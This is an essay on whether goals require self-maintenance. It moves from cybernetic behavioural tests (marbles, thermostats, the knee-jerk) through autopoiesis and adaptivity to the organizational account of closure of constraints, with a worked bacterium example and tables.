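# Self-maintenance and organizational closure as conditions on genuine goals

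## The problem of marbles, thermostats and reflexes

The behaviour of a goal-directed system aims at some result, as when a woodpecker hunts for grubs or a salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched. Many other things reach the same end state from different starting points, but nobody supposes that they aim at it. A pendulum, for example, comes to rest at the bottom of its swing wherever it is released. Philosophers and biologists have proposed several ways of telling such cases apart. Under one of them, the self-maintenance condition, a system has goals of its own only if its activity maintains its own existence. A bacterium that swims towards food meets this condition because swimming helps keep it alive, but a pendulum fails it because swinging does nothing to keep the pendulum in existence.

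*What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) traces the idea to Kant, who in 1790 described organisms as things whose parts produce and maintain one another and the whole. Modern versions come from the philosopher Mark Bickhard and from the theory of autopoiesis, which treats a living thing as a network of processes that makes its own components and boundary. Others come from an account of biological organization built on "closure of constraints", a mutual dependence among the structures that channel an organism's processes. The condition also supports an argument that present AI systems have nothing better than reflexes because they do not maintain themselves. It is easiest to understand as a proposed repair to an older test based only on behaviour.

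### The behavioural test

Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, fell out of favour in physical science because it seems to put the cause after the effect. The salmon's arrival would have to explain its swimming weeks earlier. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) proposed a way of talking about purpose that avoids this difficulty. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of wartime work on predicting the path of enemy aircraft. It helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals.

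"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets aside an object's inner structure and considers only its inputs and outputs. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The paper admits that this is vague, and ties purpose more closely to negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next so that the gap shrinks. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target works like this. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, because its hands move in an orderly way but not towards a final state.

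On this account, a goal does not need to act from the future, because the present error drives the behavior. The paper also applies the model to the human body. When patients with damage to the cerebellum lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, much as a badly damped machine overshoots its target by more and more each time.

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the approach into a general definition over the following decades. In Nagel's version, according to the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, a goal-directed system has two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system shows plasticity with respect to an end state if it can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. It shows persistence if, within limits, it adjusts its behaviour to whatever threatens to keep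 it from that state. Bedau's example of both is a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster, and when it perspires, its muscles release more water into the blood. Neither response requires a mind, and Nagel wanted a definition that would cover people, simple organisms and engines.

Biologists and engineers still use versions of the test. *What does it mean to be an agent?* defines goal-directed processes by stable end states and by changes that compensate for disturbance. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* applies similar criteria to artificial systems.

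### Marbles and thermostats

A marble in a bowl passes Nagel's test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, which is plasticity, and it rolls back after a push, which is persistence. Many systems return to a state of balance after a disturbance, and most of them have no goals. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem.

One could simply accept that marbles, thermostats and reflexes have goals. Nagel refused because the term would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. One could instead say that a system has a goal only relative to somebody's interest in where it ends up. Bedau replies that undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that caring a great deal about a marble does not give it a goal.

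Nagel's solution, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables governing the behaviour be independent of one another. His example was a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The link between them therefore comes from how the machine is built, not from natural law alone. But in the marble's case, Nagel thought, natural law ties the disturbing force directly to the restoring force.

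Bedau replies that if the bowl is broken, the marble no longer returns to the centre, so its return also depended on how the system was put together. He finds similar problems with other readings of the requirement. A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has two independent variables, and a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two independent restoring forces, but neither addition gives the pendulum a goal. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would rule out the kidneys and muscles, because they respond to the blood but not to each other.

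A behavioural condition might still work, but the prospects look poor. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds. A salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up, so behaviour can have a goal that does not exist. The same movements are also usually compatible with more than one goal.

The 1943 classification excludes the marble more easily, because it counts only active behaviour as purposeful and a marble rolling downhill supplies no energy of its own. Thermostats are harder to exclude. A thermostat that controls a heater and a cooler compares the temperature of the room with a setting of 20 degrees and switches on whichever machine will reduce the difference, whether the disturbance comes from an open window or a crowd of guests. The whole system is active, uses negative feedback and reaches its end state from both higher and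 lower temperatures.

Whether the thermostat is a counterexample depends on what the test is meant to show. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted such machines as purposeful, and so did Nagel. But the person who turned the dial chose the 20 degrees. If they had chosen 12, the thermostat would hold the room at 12 just as reliably, and neither setting is better or worse for the thermostat. The objection is that the behavioural test detects a goal here but does not show whose goal it is.

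This problem motivates the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic goals. A goal is extrinsic if a system has it only relative to the purposes of someone who made or uses the system, and intrinsic if the system has it because of what it is and does, whether or not anyone assigned it. Mossio and Bich argue that the cybernetic approach cannot make this distinction, because it defines a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps some variable, regardless of whether a designer chose that range or the system needs it to exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the term differently when they called their torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". They meant that target-seeking is built into its mechanism, but the torpedo's goal is extrinsic in the later sense.

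Goals also differ from functions. A goal is an end towards which some behaviour or process tends, while a function is what a thing is for. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both, the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright's example was freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that this behaviour keeps light intensity roughly constant, which Wright took to be its goal. He took its function to be securing a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks that avoiding predators is a likelier function, but that would still be different from the goal. A thermostat's goal and function both come from outside it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that a user or designer assigns a thermostat's function, whereas the parts of an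 organism have theirs by helping to maintain the organism.

### The knee-jerk

When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, a muscle in the thigh contracts and the lower leg kicks. If someone holds the shin down, the muscle still contracts, and no other movement replaces the kick. A reflex in this sense is a response that follows a stimulus in the same way even when it doesn't produce its usual result.

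The knee-jerk therefore fails the test of plasticity, as it should. It became important in the debate as an objection to the biologist Ernst Mayr's rival view. In *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974), Mayr distinguished two sorts of process that run to an end state. Teleomatic processes reach it through natural law alone. His examples, which he repeated in *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, were a stone falling to the floor and a red-hot piece of iron cooling to room temperature. Teleonomic processes owe their direction to a program, above all a genetic one. The marble is teleomatic, so Mayr's view excludes it. But Nagel objected, as Okasha reports, that the knee reflex is also programmed and does not look goal-directed. Nagel's own two marks exclude the reflex but admit the marble. Okasha also objects to Mayr's view that the genome is a poor candidate for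 a program, because the activity of genes depends so heavily on their surroundings.

Unlike a reflex, a desire can produce many different actions toward the same end. A thirsty person who finds the kitchen tap dry will try the bathroom, then a neighbour or a shop. These movements have little in common except that each might lead to water. Rosenblueth and colleagues made the same point about reaching for a glass, where we choose the purpose and the particular muscle contractions follow without our choosing them. Variability of means became the natural mark of wanting something because it appears in just those cases where a fixed response would fail.

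Experimental psychologists have looked for a stricter test of goal-directed behavior. Okasha discusses Anthony Dickinson's criteria, the first of which is that the behavior must depend on whether the animal still wants the outcome. To test this, an experimenter takes a rat that has learned to press a lever for a reward and conditions it to find the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing anyway, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson also requires that the animal be able to learn when the reward comes to depend on a different action. Okasha finds this second requirement too strong, since an animal might act from something like beliefs and desires without tracking cause and effect so closely.

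Flexible behaviour can also have a simple source. Hunting *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way. Experiments show that they follow a rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they appear to plan their route. People also readily call some behaviour purposeful even though it can't be corrected once it has begun. The 1943 essay classes a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful, for example, though the strike is probably too fast to correct. Variation of means is good evidence that a system is doing more than reacting, but it leaves many cases between reflexes and desires unclear.

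### Self-maintenance as an amendment

Plasticity distinguishes thirst from the knee-jerk reflex, but the marble's behaviour is also plastic, and plasticity doesn't determine whose goal the thermostat pursues. Bedau argues that the marble's behaviour isn't goal-directed because it is of no value to anything. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl. The object moves exactly as the marble did, but its movement benefits the animal and serves one of the animal's goals. Other writers have proposed that goal-directed behaviour must have a history of natural selection or come from an inner state that represents the goal.

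The self-maintenance condition instead requires that a system's activity help explain why the system still exists. In Mossio and Bich's example, the heart's contractions circulate the blood, which helps maintain the organism, including the heart. They identify the goal of such an organization with the conditions of its own existence. This goal is intrinsic because no designer has to set it. A knife, by contrast, has the goal of cutting, which does not keep knives in existence. Cuciniello's (2026) partly critical study of this approach, *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, likewise places an artefact's goal in its maker's mind.

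The proposal relies on a physical difference between things that last by themselves and things that do not. An iron bar that has cooled to room temperature is at equilibrium and stays as it is if left alone. A living cell is far from equilibrium. A continuing flow of energy and matter keeps it in its ordered state, and it decays when the flow stops. Something can be steady without being at equilibrium in this sense. The water content of the blood hardly changes, so Bedau counts the mechanism that regulates it among his "equilibrium systems", but the animal has to use energy to keep it steady.

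The marble fails the condition because it rests at equilibrium and nothing it does keeps it in existence. It would last just as long on a shelf. The thermostat corrects errors and controls machines that burn fuel or draw current, but what it regulates is the room. Its switch and wiring do not depend on the temperature staying at 20 degrees rather than 12, and its activity repairs none of its own parts, so it has a goal only in the extrinsic sense.

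The knee-jerk is a harder case because the patient is a self-maintaining system, and reflexes of this kind help to keep a standing person upright. The reflex pathway alone does not meet the condition, since a few nerve cells and a muscle cannot keep themselves alive without the rest of the body. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* argues that a part which can maintain itself only within a larger unit is a poor candidate for goals, and that the larger unit may be a better one. The patient as a whole does meet the condition, but the kick is still a reflex because it lacks plasticity. Self-maintenance therefore has to supplement the behavioural test rather than replace it, because a thermostat can vary what it does without maintaining itself, and an animal that maintains itself can still respond to a tap on the knee in one fixed way.

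## Autopoiesis and adaptivity: from self-production to goals

The self-maintenance condition requires an account of how a system can maintain itself. The best-known account began in the 1960s, when medical students at the University of Chile kept asking their biology teacher, Humberto Maturana, what had begun with the first living systems and stayed the same in every generation since. Maturana tried listing features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he could not tell when a list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. He and his colleague Francisco Varela published their answer in Spanish in 1972 and called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-producing".

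### A network that makes its own parts

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components which, through their interactions, continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space by fixing its boundary. The standard example is a living cell. Its nucleic acids take part in making proteins, some of those proteins are enzymes that help make the membrane's fats, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough to react.

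The word "machine" signals that the theory appeals to no special life force. On this view, a machine's organization is the set of relations among its parts that make it the kind of machine it is. Its structure is the particular parts and relations it has at a given moment. A cell constantly replaces its molecules, so its structure changes, but its organization stays the same. Many machines hold some variable steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature, and an autopoietic machine does this with its own organization.

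Maturana and Varela explain the definition with examples of things that fail it. A car contains many linked processes, but none of them makes its pistons or doors. A crystal's organization consists of the positions of its parts and involves no continuing production. Some chemical reactions produce their own catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, but they need a flask or other container that they do not make. Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for life.

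### The 1974 model

*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974), the first English-language paper on the theory, included a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system. The simulation takes place on a two-dimensional grid with three kinds of element: substrate, catalyst and link. Substrate elements are the raw material. They fill most of the grid and move about at random. When two of them lie next to the catalyst, they can combine into a single link.

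Each link can bond to at most two others, so links form chains. A chain sometimes closes into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through this ring, but the catalyst and the links can't, so the ring works as a membrane. Substrate keeps entering, and the catalyst keeps turning it into new links, which stay inside.

Links also decay at random, each turning back into two substrate elements. When a link in the membrane decays, it leaves a gap through which the catalyst could escape. But loose links drift inside the membrane, and if one reaches the gap and bonds to the two broken ends, it repairs the membrane. The membrane lasts because the catalyst keeps producing links, and production continues in the same place because the membrane keeps the catalyst and the links together. If a gap stays open too long, the catalyst drifts out and the unit falls apart.

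The rules specify only what happens when particular elements meet or decay. The repair follows from these rules, although none of them is about membranes or repair. The model falls short of the definition in one respect, because no rule produces the catalyst, which does not decay and is supplied by the programmer at the start. Whether a simulated cell can maintain itself, or only depicts something that does, is a separate question.

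### Purpose as a way of describing

In the original theory, saying that the loose link moves into the gap in order to repair the membrane is only a way of talking. Maturana and Varela devote a chapter to the "dispensability of teleonomy", where teleonomy means the apparent possession of a purpose or project, and conclude that "living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems".

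Maturana and Varela argue that to explain what a machine does, one states the relations among its components and the rules by which they change. Each state then follows from the one before. On their account, an observer introduces purpose by placing the machine in a wider setting and connecting its output with that setting. The observer can explain an early state by a later one only because the observer has both in mind at once. Maturana and Varela allow that talk of purpose can help a listener picture a machine, but they deny that it refers to any process in the machine. They apply the same reasoning to development, holding that an embryo is a complete living unity at every moment and not an unfinished adult.

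They explain their goal-like claim that a living system "subordinates" all its changes to maintaining its organization as a condition of there being a living system to talk about. A cell disintegrates if a change destroys its autopoiesis, so any cell that an observer finds has undergone only changes that left its autopoiesis intact. They likewise treat regulation as a term that belongs to an observer's description and does not refer to an actual process in the autopoietic organization.

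The original theory of autopoiesis gave an exact account of self-maintenance but ruled out any role for goals in that account. A supporter of the self-maintenance condition therefore cannot simply cite autopoiesis as support.

### Jonas on metabolism

Varela later changed his view. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) combines autopoiesis with the philosophy of Hans Jonas and argues that organisms do have intrinsic goals. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, dates a change across enactive theory to this paper. Enactive theory, which Varela helped to found, treats the mind as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. Varela's later version of autopoiesis was already moving in this direction, and *Feeling the signs* distinguishes it from his original account with Maturana.

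Jonas had worked on organisms since the early 1950s, independently of the biologists in Santiago. He took metabolism to be the defining feature of life. The matter in an organism keeps changing while its form persists, and an organism that stopped exchanging matter would be dead. A living organism is therefore partly independent of any particular matter, but it always needs new matter, and the supply may fail.

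In a 1968 passage quoted in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), Jonas writes of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". He reasons that a substance that continues by inertia doesn't have to do anything to continue, whereas an organism will cease to exist unless it does certain things. An organism can therefore succeed or fail at continuing to exist.

An organism will stop existing unless it takes in food, but this dependence does not obviously make continued existence a goal. Jonas argues from experience that we know from our own case what it is to strive to go on living, and can recognize the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. In a phrase that Weber and Varela quote, "life can only be known by life". This argument is more persuasive for a dog than for a bacterium. People also see striving in things that have none, and Jonas's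 appeal to experience provides no independent way to check whether they are right about the bacterium.

Weber and Varela thought that autopoiesis supplied the empirical theory Jonas had lacked. They argue that a system that produces itself has two kinds of purpose. The basic one is to maintain its own identity. The second follows from the first, because things around the system acquire meaning according to how they affect that basic purpose. Their example, which Varela had used in 1991, is sucrose. Sucrose in a test tube is not food, but it becomes food when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to maintain itself. For the bacterium, things then divide into those to approach and those to avoid.

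*Living systems*, a critique of enactive theory, holds that nothing in the interaction between an organism and its environment justifies these terms. It accepts the older theory that natural processes, including life, have no goals or purposes. The sucrose example does not answer this critique by itself. Petrol is fuel only in relation to an engine, yet nobody concludes that an engine has a point of view. Sucrose differs from petrol because it helps keep the bacterium in existence, while petrol keeps an engine running. The self-maintenance condition depends on this difference, but showing that the difference creates a goal takes further argument.

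### Di Paolo's objection

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the same tradition, accepted that organisms have intrinsic goals but argued in 2005 that autopoiesis alone cannot explain them.

His objection starts from the fact that autopoiesis does not come in degrees, which Maturana and Varela themselves insist on when they discuss the origin of life. As far as autopoiesis is concerned, a disturbed cell either keeps its organization or disintegrates. A well-fed cell and a cell about to starve are equally autopoietic, so by the theory's terms neither is doing better than the other.

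But the goals that Weber and Varela describe require such a sense. More sugar has to be better for the bacterium than less, and a poison has to be bad for it while it is still alive. An organism that is ill, tired or stressed is alive but worse off. A cell that merely withstands disturbances until one destroys it also has no reason to move towards food, because its autopoiesis is intact for as long as it is alive. Autopoiesis supplies at most one standard, continued existence, and a cell that fails to meet it no longer exists to respond.

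Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoietic theory is mostly compatible with an emphasis on adaptive interaction and on the instability of living systems. They may be right, but Di Paolo's point still requires an addition to the original theory. Maturana and Varela describe autopoietic machines as compensating for disturbances, but compensation in their sense includes any change that leaves the organization intact, whether or not the cell responds differently to danger and safety. They also denied that regulation is an actual process in the organization.

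### Adaptivity and precariousness

He proposed adding adaptivity. A system is adaptive if it can, in some circumstances, regulate its states and its relation to its surroundings when it comes close enough to the limits of its survival. It must respond differently to tendencies that carry it towards a limit and those that carry it away, and it must weaken or reverse the dangerous ones so that it does not cross the limit.

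An adaptive system changes what it does as danger grows, whereas a tough one may simply withstand it. Suppose rain dilutes a pond and water begins to flow into two cells. One has a membrane strong enough to hold whatever happens, and the other has pumps that work harder as the cell swells. Both survive, but only the cell with the pumps is adaptive. Its response takes time, since the cell has to register the swelling, pump harder, reverse the flow and then slow the pumps.

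This answers the objection about degrees, because two living states can now differ in how close they are to a limit and in whether the system is moving towards or away from it. A cell drifting towards starvation is worse off than one that is recovering, even if both have the same amount of energy at that moment.

Adaptivity alone does not distinguish a cell from a thermostat, because a thermostat also counters drift in either direction. The difference is that a cell is precarious, meaning that each of its parts and processes would run down without the activity of the rest. An enzyme removed from the cell breaks down and is not replaced, and the reactions it supported stop, whereas a thermostat's wiring lasts for years even when the thermostat is not running. Precariousness explains why the limit a cell avoids is its own and not a designer's, since the cell's parts will decay if it stops working,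 whatever any observer thinks.

The original theory left this out of its definition. Maturana and Varela knew that a cell needs energy and that the relations of production vanish when the processes stop. But they held that energy and thermodynamics concern only how a particular system gets built, not what makes it autopoietic. A system with everlasting parts would need no upkeep, so a theory that connects goals with need has to exclude such a system.

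### Three conditions on agency

Barandiaran and colleagues use these ideas to define agency. They start with an everyday description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm, and derive three conditions from it.

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", but nothing in the objects makes them one thing. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell stops the regress because it makes its own boundary.

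The condition called interactional asymmetry requires that the system be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. This is hard to define precisely. Requiring the system to supply the energy, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did in 1943, would exclude a gliding bird, which steers but gets most of its energy from the wind. A statistical test of whether changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings could fail to distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls, because both interact with gravity and the air in nearly the same way except for a split second at the start.

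Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask whether the system changes the terms of the interaction. They write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment and Q for the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. In slightly simplified notation, their equations are:

dS/dt = F(S, E), given Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), given Q

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

The top two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The last line introduces an asymmetry, because the agent's own state alters some of the conditions, p, for a limited period. By pushing off with the legs, the diver changes an interaction with solid ground into one with empty air. Similarly, a bird that tilts a wing changes how the wind acts on it. An agent makes such changes repeatedly and systematically, though not all the time.

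The remaining condition, normativity, requires that the activity answer to a norm of the system's own. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of motion, but an animal can fail to find food. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from that person's body and uses its energy, and it is still not an action, because it isn't directed by any norm. The examples that Barandiaran and colleagues discuss show how the conditions work separately:

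| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell absorbing or losing water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

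They then describe a sort of organization that would meet all the conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network also regulates its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain it. The mutual dependence gives the system its individuality. Its norms come from what the network needs to continue, and the asymmetry comes from the regulation.

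Metabolism is not part of this definition. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits might form the right kind of network, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions do not require an agent to be alive. The conditions can therefore serve as a test for machines, including language models, as well as for organisms.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

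A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a roughly straight line for a while, turns at random and swims off again. If the concentration of sugar has been rising, it swims for longer before it turns, so it drifts towards the sugar. It does this without any map of its surroundings, because it detects only changes in concentration.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bacterium has an energy reserve of 10 units and uses 1 unit a minute to repair its parts. If the reserve falls to 2 units, the bacterium can no longer maintain its membrane and dies. At its starting location, it gains 0.6 units a minute from the sugar it absorbs, so its reserve falls by 0.4 units a minute.

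In the run without regulation, the bacterium swims and turns at random regardless of the sugar, and on average it stays where it is. Its reserve after t minutes is 10 − 0.4t, which reaches the limit of 2 after 20 minutes.

In the run with regulation, the bacterium behaves the same way for the first 10 minutes, until its reserve has fallen to 6. It then begins to swim for longer whenever the sugar concentration is rising. As it moves up the gradient, its intake rises by 0.1 units per minute each minute. Its reserve s minutes after regulation begins is 6 − 0.4s + 0.05s². The reserve keeps falling for another 4 minutes, until intake equals upkeep, and then recovers.

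| Minutes from the start | Reserve without regulation | Reserve with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 14 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 (dies) | 7.0 |

Both bacteria are autopoietic until the twentieth minute. The unregulated bacterium still fully meets that criterion at minute 18, two minutes before it dies. Adaptivity distinguishes the two runs much earlier. From minute 10 the regulated bacterium responds to a tendency that would carry it to the limit, and by minute 14 it has reversed it. It acts while it still has three times the reserve at which it would die. This fits Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which allows an agent to respond to an imbalance that does not yet threaten its existence.

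Both bacteria also meet the condition of individuality, because each produces its own parts and membrane. Both swim under their own power, and each turn changes how much sugar they will meet, so arguably both meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. They differ in normativity. More sugar would be good for the unregulated bacterium, but that does not affect how it swims. Its movements resemble the tremor, which comes from the person but follows no norm. The regulated bacterium changes its swimming according to what keeps it alive, so it meets all three conditions.

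A bacterium can survive without being adaptive. Suppose that, by luck, an unregulated bacterium's random turns carry it up the sugar gradient as fast as a regulated one. Its reserve will follow the same curve, and it will live. If the sugar were then moved to the other side of the dish, the regulated bacterium would turn round and follow it, while the lucky one would go on swimming at random. This ability to adjust is the plasticity that the older behavioural test was meant to detect. Adaptivity therefore brings part of that test back into the self-maintenance condition, and adds that the system must be regulating its own survival.

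Under the added requirement, two bacteria can behave identically even though only one has the goal of reaching sugar, which some readers will find hard to accept. Imagine a bacterium with the same swimming mechanism as an ordinary one, working from the start, but with parts that never decay. It needs no upkeep and would last for ever in plain water. It still swims up the gradient and follows the sugar when somebody moves it. Rosenblueth and colleagues would call its behaviour purposeful, and an observer with a microscope could not tell it from an ordinary bacterium. On the self-maintenance condition, however, it does not have the goal of reaching sugar, because its existence does not depend on getting there, and a defender of the condition has to say that its swimming is like the work of a thermostat.

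## Closure of constraints and the argument that it creates goals

A cell is precarious because its parts keep one another going, but the parts of nonliving systems can also seem to do this. Rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes and seas, and water evaporates from them and falls again as rain. If any kind of mutual support were enough for a goal, the water cycle would have one. Since about 2009, a group of philosophers and theoretical biologists, most of them in Paris and San Sebastián, has tried to define the kind of mutual dependence that distinguishes organisms and to argue that it gives them goals. They call their theory the organizational account.

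### From Kant to the work-constraint cycle

*Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013) quotes the passage in which Kant calls an organism a "natural purpose" because each of its parts exists by means of the others and for their sake. The parts of a computer are not related in this way, and they stay as they are when someone takes the machine apart. Kant could not easily fit the idea of a natural purpose into his view of natural science, which allowed only purposeless laws and causes that act from outside.

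The French physiologist Claude Bernard gave the idea a scientific form in the 1860s and 1870s. He distinguished the laws of nature, which hold everywhere, from the *milieu*, the local conditions that determine what happens in a particular place. An organism has an internal milieu, in which every component helps create the conditions the others need to exist. These conditions stay nearly constant while the surroundings change. Walter Cannon's theory of homeostasis (1929) and then cybernetics took up the idea that internal conditions stay constant. Mossio and Bich object that both describe how feedback stabilizes a system that already exists, but leave out how an organism produces the parts of its own feedback loops.

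The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen tried to specify how an organism is closed even though food and energy constantly flow through it. In *Life Itself* (1991) he borrowed two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. When an enzyme turns a substrate A into a product B, A is the material cause, because it becomes B, and the enzyme is the efficient cause, because it brings the change about. Rosen wrote this as a mapping, f: A → B, where f is the enzyme. A bacterium takes its materials from outside but makes its own enzymes. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it has this property.

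Rosen also included ends, or final causes, in his account. If x is an efficient cause of y in a closed system, then y in turn contributes to the existence of x and helps explain why x is there. He called y the final cause of x. This doesn't require y to act backwards in time, because his scheme describes which things depend on which and leaves out the order of events.

Rosen's scheme is so abstract that it is hard to tell what counts as an efficient cause in a real cell. The biologist Stuart Kauffman offered a physical answer in 2000. He treated work as a constrained release of energy. For example, a cylinder constrains hot gas so that it pushes a piston instead of spreading out. Somebody has to make an engine's cylinder before the engine can run, but a cell uses some of the work it obtains to build membranes, enzymes and other structures that make further work possible. Kauffman called this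 loop a work-constraint cycle, but he did not specify how its constraints must depend on one another.

### When a structure is a constraint

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, combine Rosen's closure with Kauffman's constraints. Take a process in which A becomes B. A structure C is a constraint on this process at a timescale τ, roughly the time the process needs, if and only if:

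1. C makes a difference to how B comes about at τ.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process at τ.

Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen. Without them oxygen would only diffuse through the body, but with them it gets near every cell, and the layout of the vessels stays the same while the blood circulates. An enzyme changes when it binds to its substrate but returns to its original state by the end of the reaction. A constraint must affect a process and be left unchanged by it at the same timescale. Over longer periods the body grows new vessels and enzymes break down, but both are still constraints over the time in which they act.

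A constraint gives no matter or energy to the process it affects, since losing either would change the constraint. Montévil and Mossio identify the constraint in the heart as its architecture, including its shape and the tissue that conducts electrical signals, which is nearly the same after a beat as before it. The heart seems to pass energy to the blood, but they count the chemical energy in its muscle cells as part of the process, which uses it up and turns it into the movement of blood. Constraints don't usually make strictly impossible processes possible. Many reactions in a cell could occur without an enzyme, but they might take centuries.

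### Dependence and closure

Constraints wear out, so something has to repair or replace them. In Montévil and Mossio's sense, a constraint C₁ depends on another constraint C₂ if C₂ constrains a process that produces the features C₁ needs to work. An enzyme depends in this way on ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for the assembly. Two constraints can work one after the other without either depending on the other. An oven bakes flour that a mill has ground, so the baking depends on the milling, but the oven does not depend on the mill because the mill did not help make the oven.

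A set of constraints is closed if and only if:

1. Each member depends directly on at least one other member.
2. Each member has at least one other member that depends on it.
3. The set cannot be split into two closed sets.

C₁ depends directly on C₂ when the process that C₂ constrains produces the relevant feature of C₁ with no further process in between. Montévil and Mossio use this requirement to exclude looser kinds of mutual benefit. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, the members benefit from one another, but several further processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body.

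The table below applies the definitions to a simplified human body in cold weather. It treats the upkeep of each organ as a single process that takes supplies from the blood and results in healthy tissue.

| Structure | Process it constrains | Time the process takes | Depends on | Helps to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Chemical energy in muscle becomes movement of blood | About a second | Vessels, lungs, coat | Vessels, lungs, milk ducts |
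| Vessels | Blood travels round the body | About a minute | Heart, lungs, coat | Heart, lungs, milk ducts |
| Lungs | Oxygen passes from the air into the blood | A few seconds | Heart, vessels, coat | Heart, vessels, milk ducts |
| Winter coat | Heat escapes from the body | Minutes | None of the others | Heart, vessels, lungs, milk ducts |
| Milk ducts | Milk flows out of the breast | Minutes | Heart, vessels, lungs, coat | None of the others |

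At this level of detail, the heart, vessels and lungs form a closed set. The coat is not part of it, because it helps to maintain the organs but they do nothing to maintain it. The milk ducts are not part of it either, because the organs maintain them but the milk feeds someone else.

In a more detailed description, the heart, vessels and lungs do not form a closed set on their own. Blood only delivers supplies, and ribosomes and enzymes inside the heart's cells build the tissue. The heart therefore depends on the lungs only indirectly, and a closed set has to include that cellular machinery. Montévil and Mossio accept that nobody has a complete list of an organism's constraints, and they attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the description available. By this rule, the heart, vessels and lungs are only part of a closed system, so the theory does not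 give the circulation a goal separate from the body's.

The definitions also imply that any loop of constraints working at different speeds must include at least one constraint that depends on a slower one and at least one that depends on a faster one. If every constraint depended on a slower one, following the loop back to its start would make the first constraint slower than itself. In the table, the heart depends on the vessels, which constrain a slower process, and the vessels depend on the heart, which constrains a faster one. When a slow constraint depends on a fast one, the fast process has to repeat. One heartbeat does almost nothing for the wall of an artery, but a steady beat over many weeks keeps it alive.

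### Why the water cycle is not closed

The water cycle is circular, but it is not closed in this sense. Each stage turns into the next, so a cloud does not stay the same while it produces rain. In Rosen's terms, the cloud is a material cause of the rain. The main constraints on the water are the slopes and hollows of the land, which the cycle does not make.

Rivers are a difficult case for this argument because they dig the beds that channel their water. Mossio and Bich reply that the water cycle would exist even if no river changed its bed. The circulation of the blood, by contrast, would soon stop if it did nothing to maintain the heart and vessels. Their reply is convincing for the water cycle as a whole, but less so for a particular river that dug its own course over thousands of years. Even so, a river and its bed do not form a closed set under Montévil and Mossio's definition, which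 requires at least two constraints that maintain each other.

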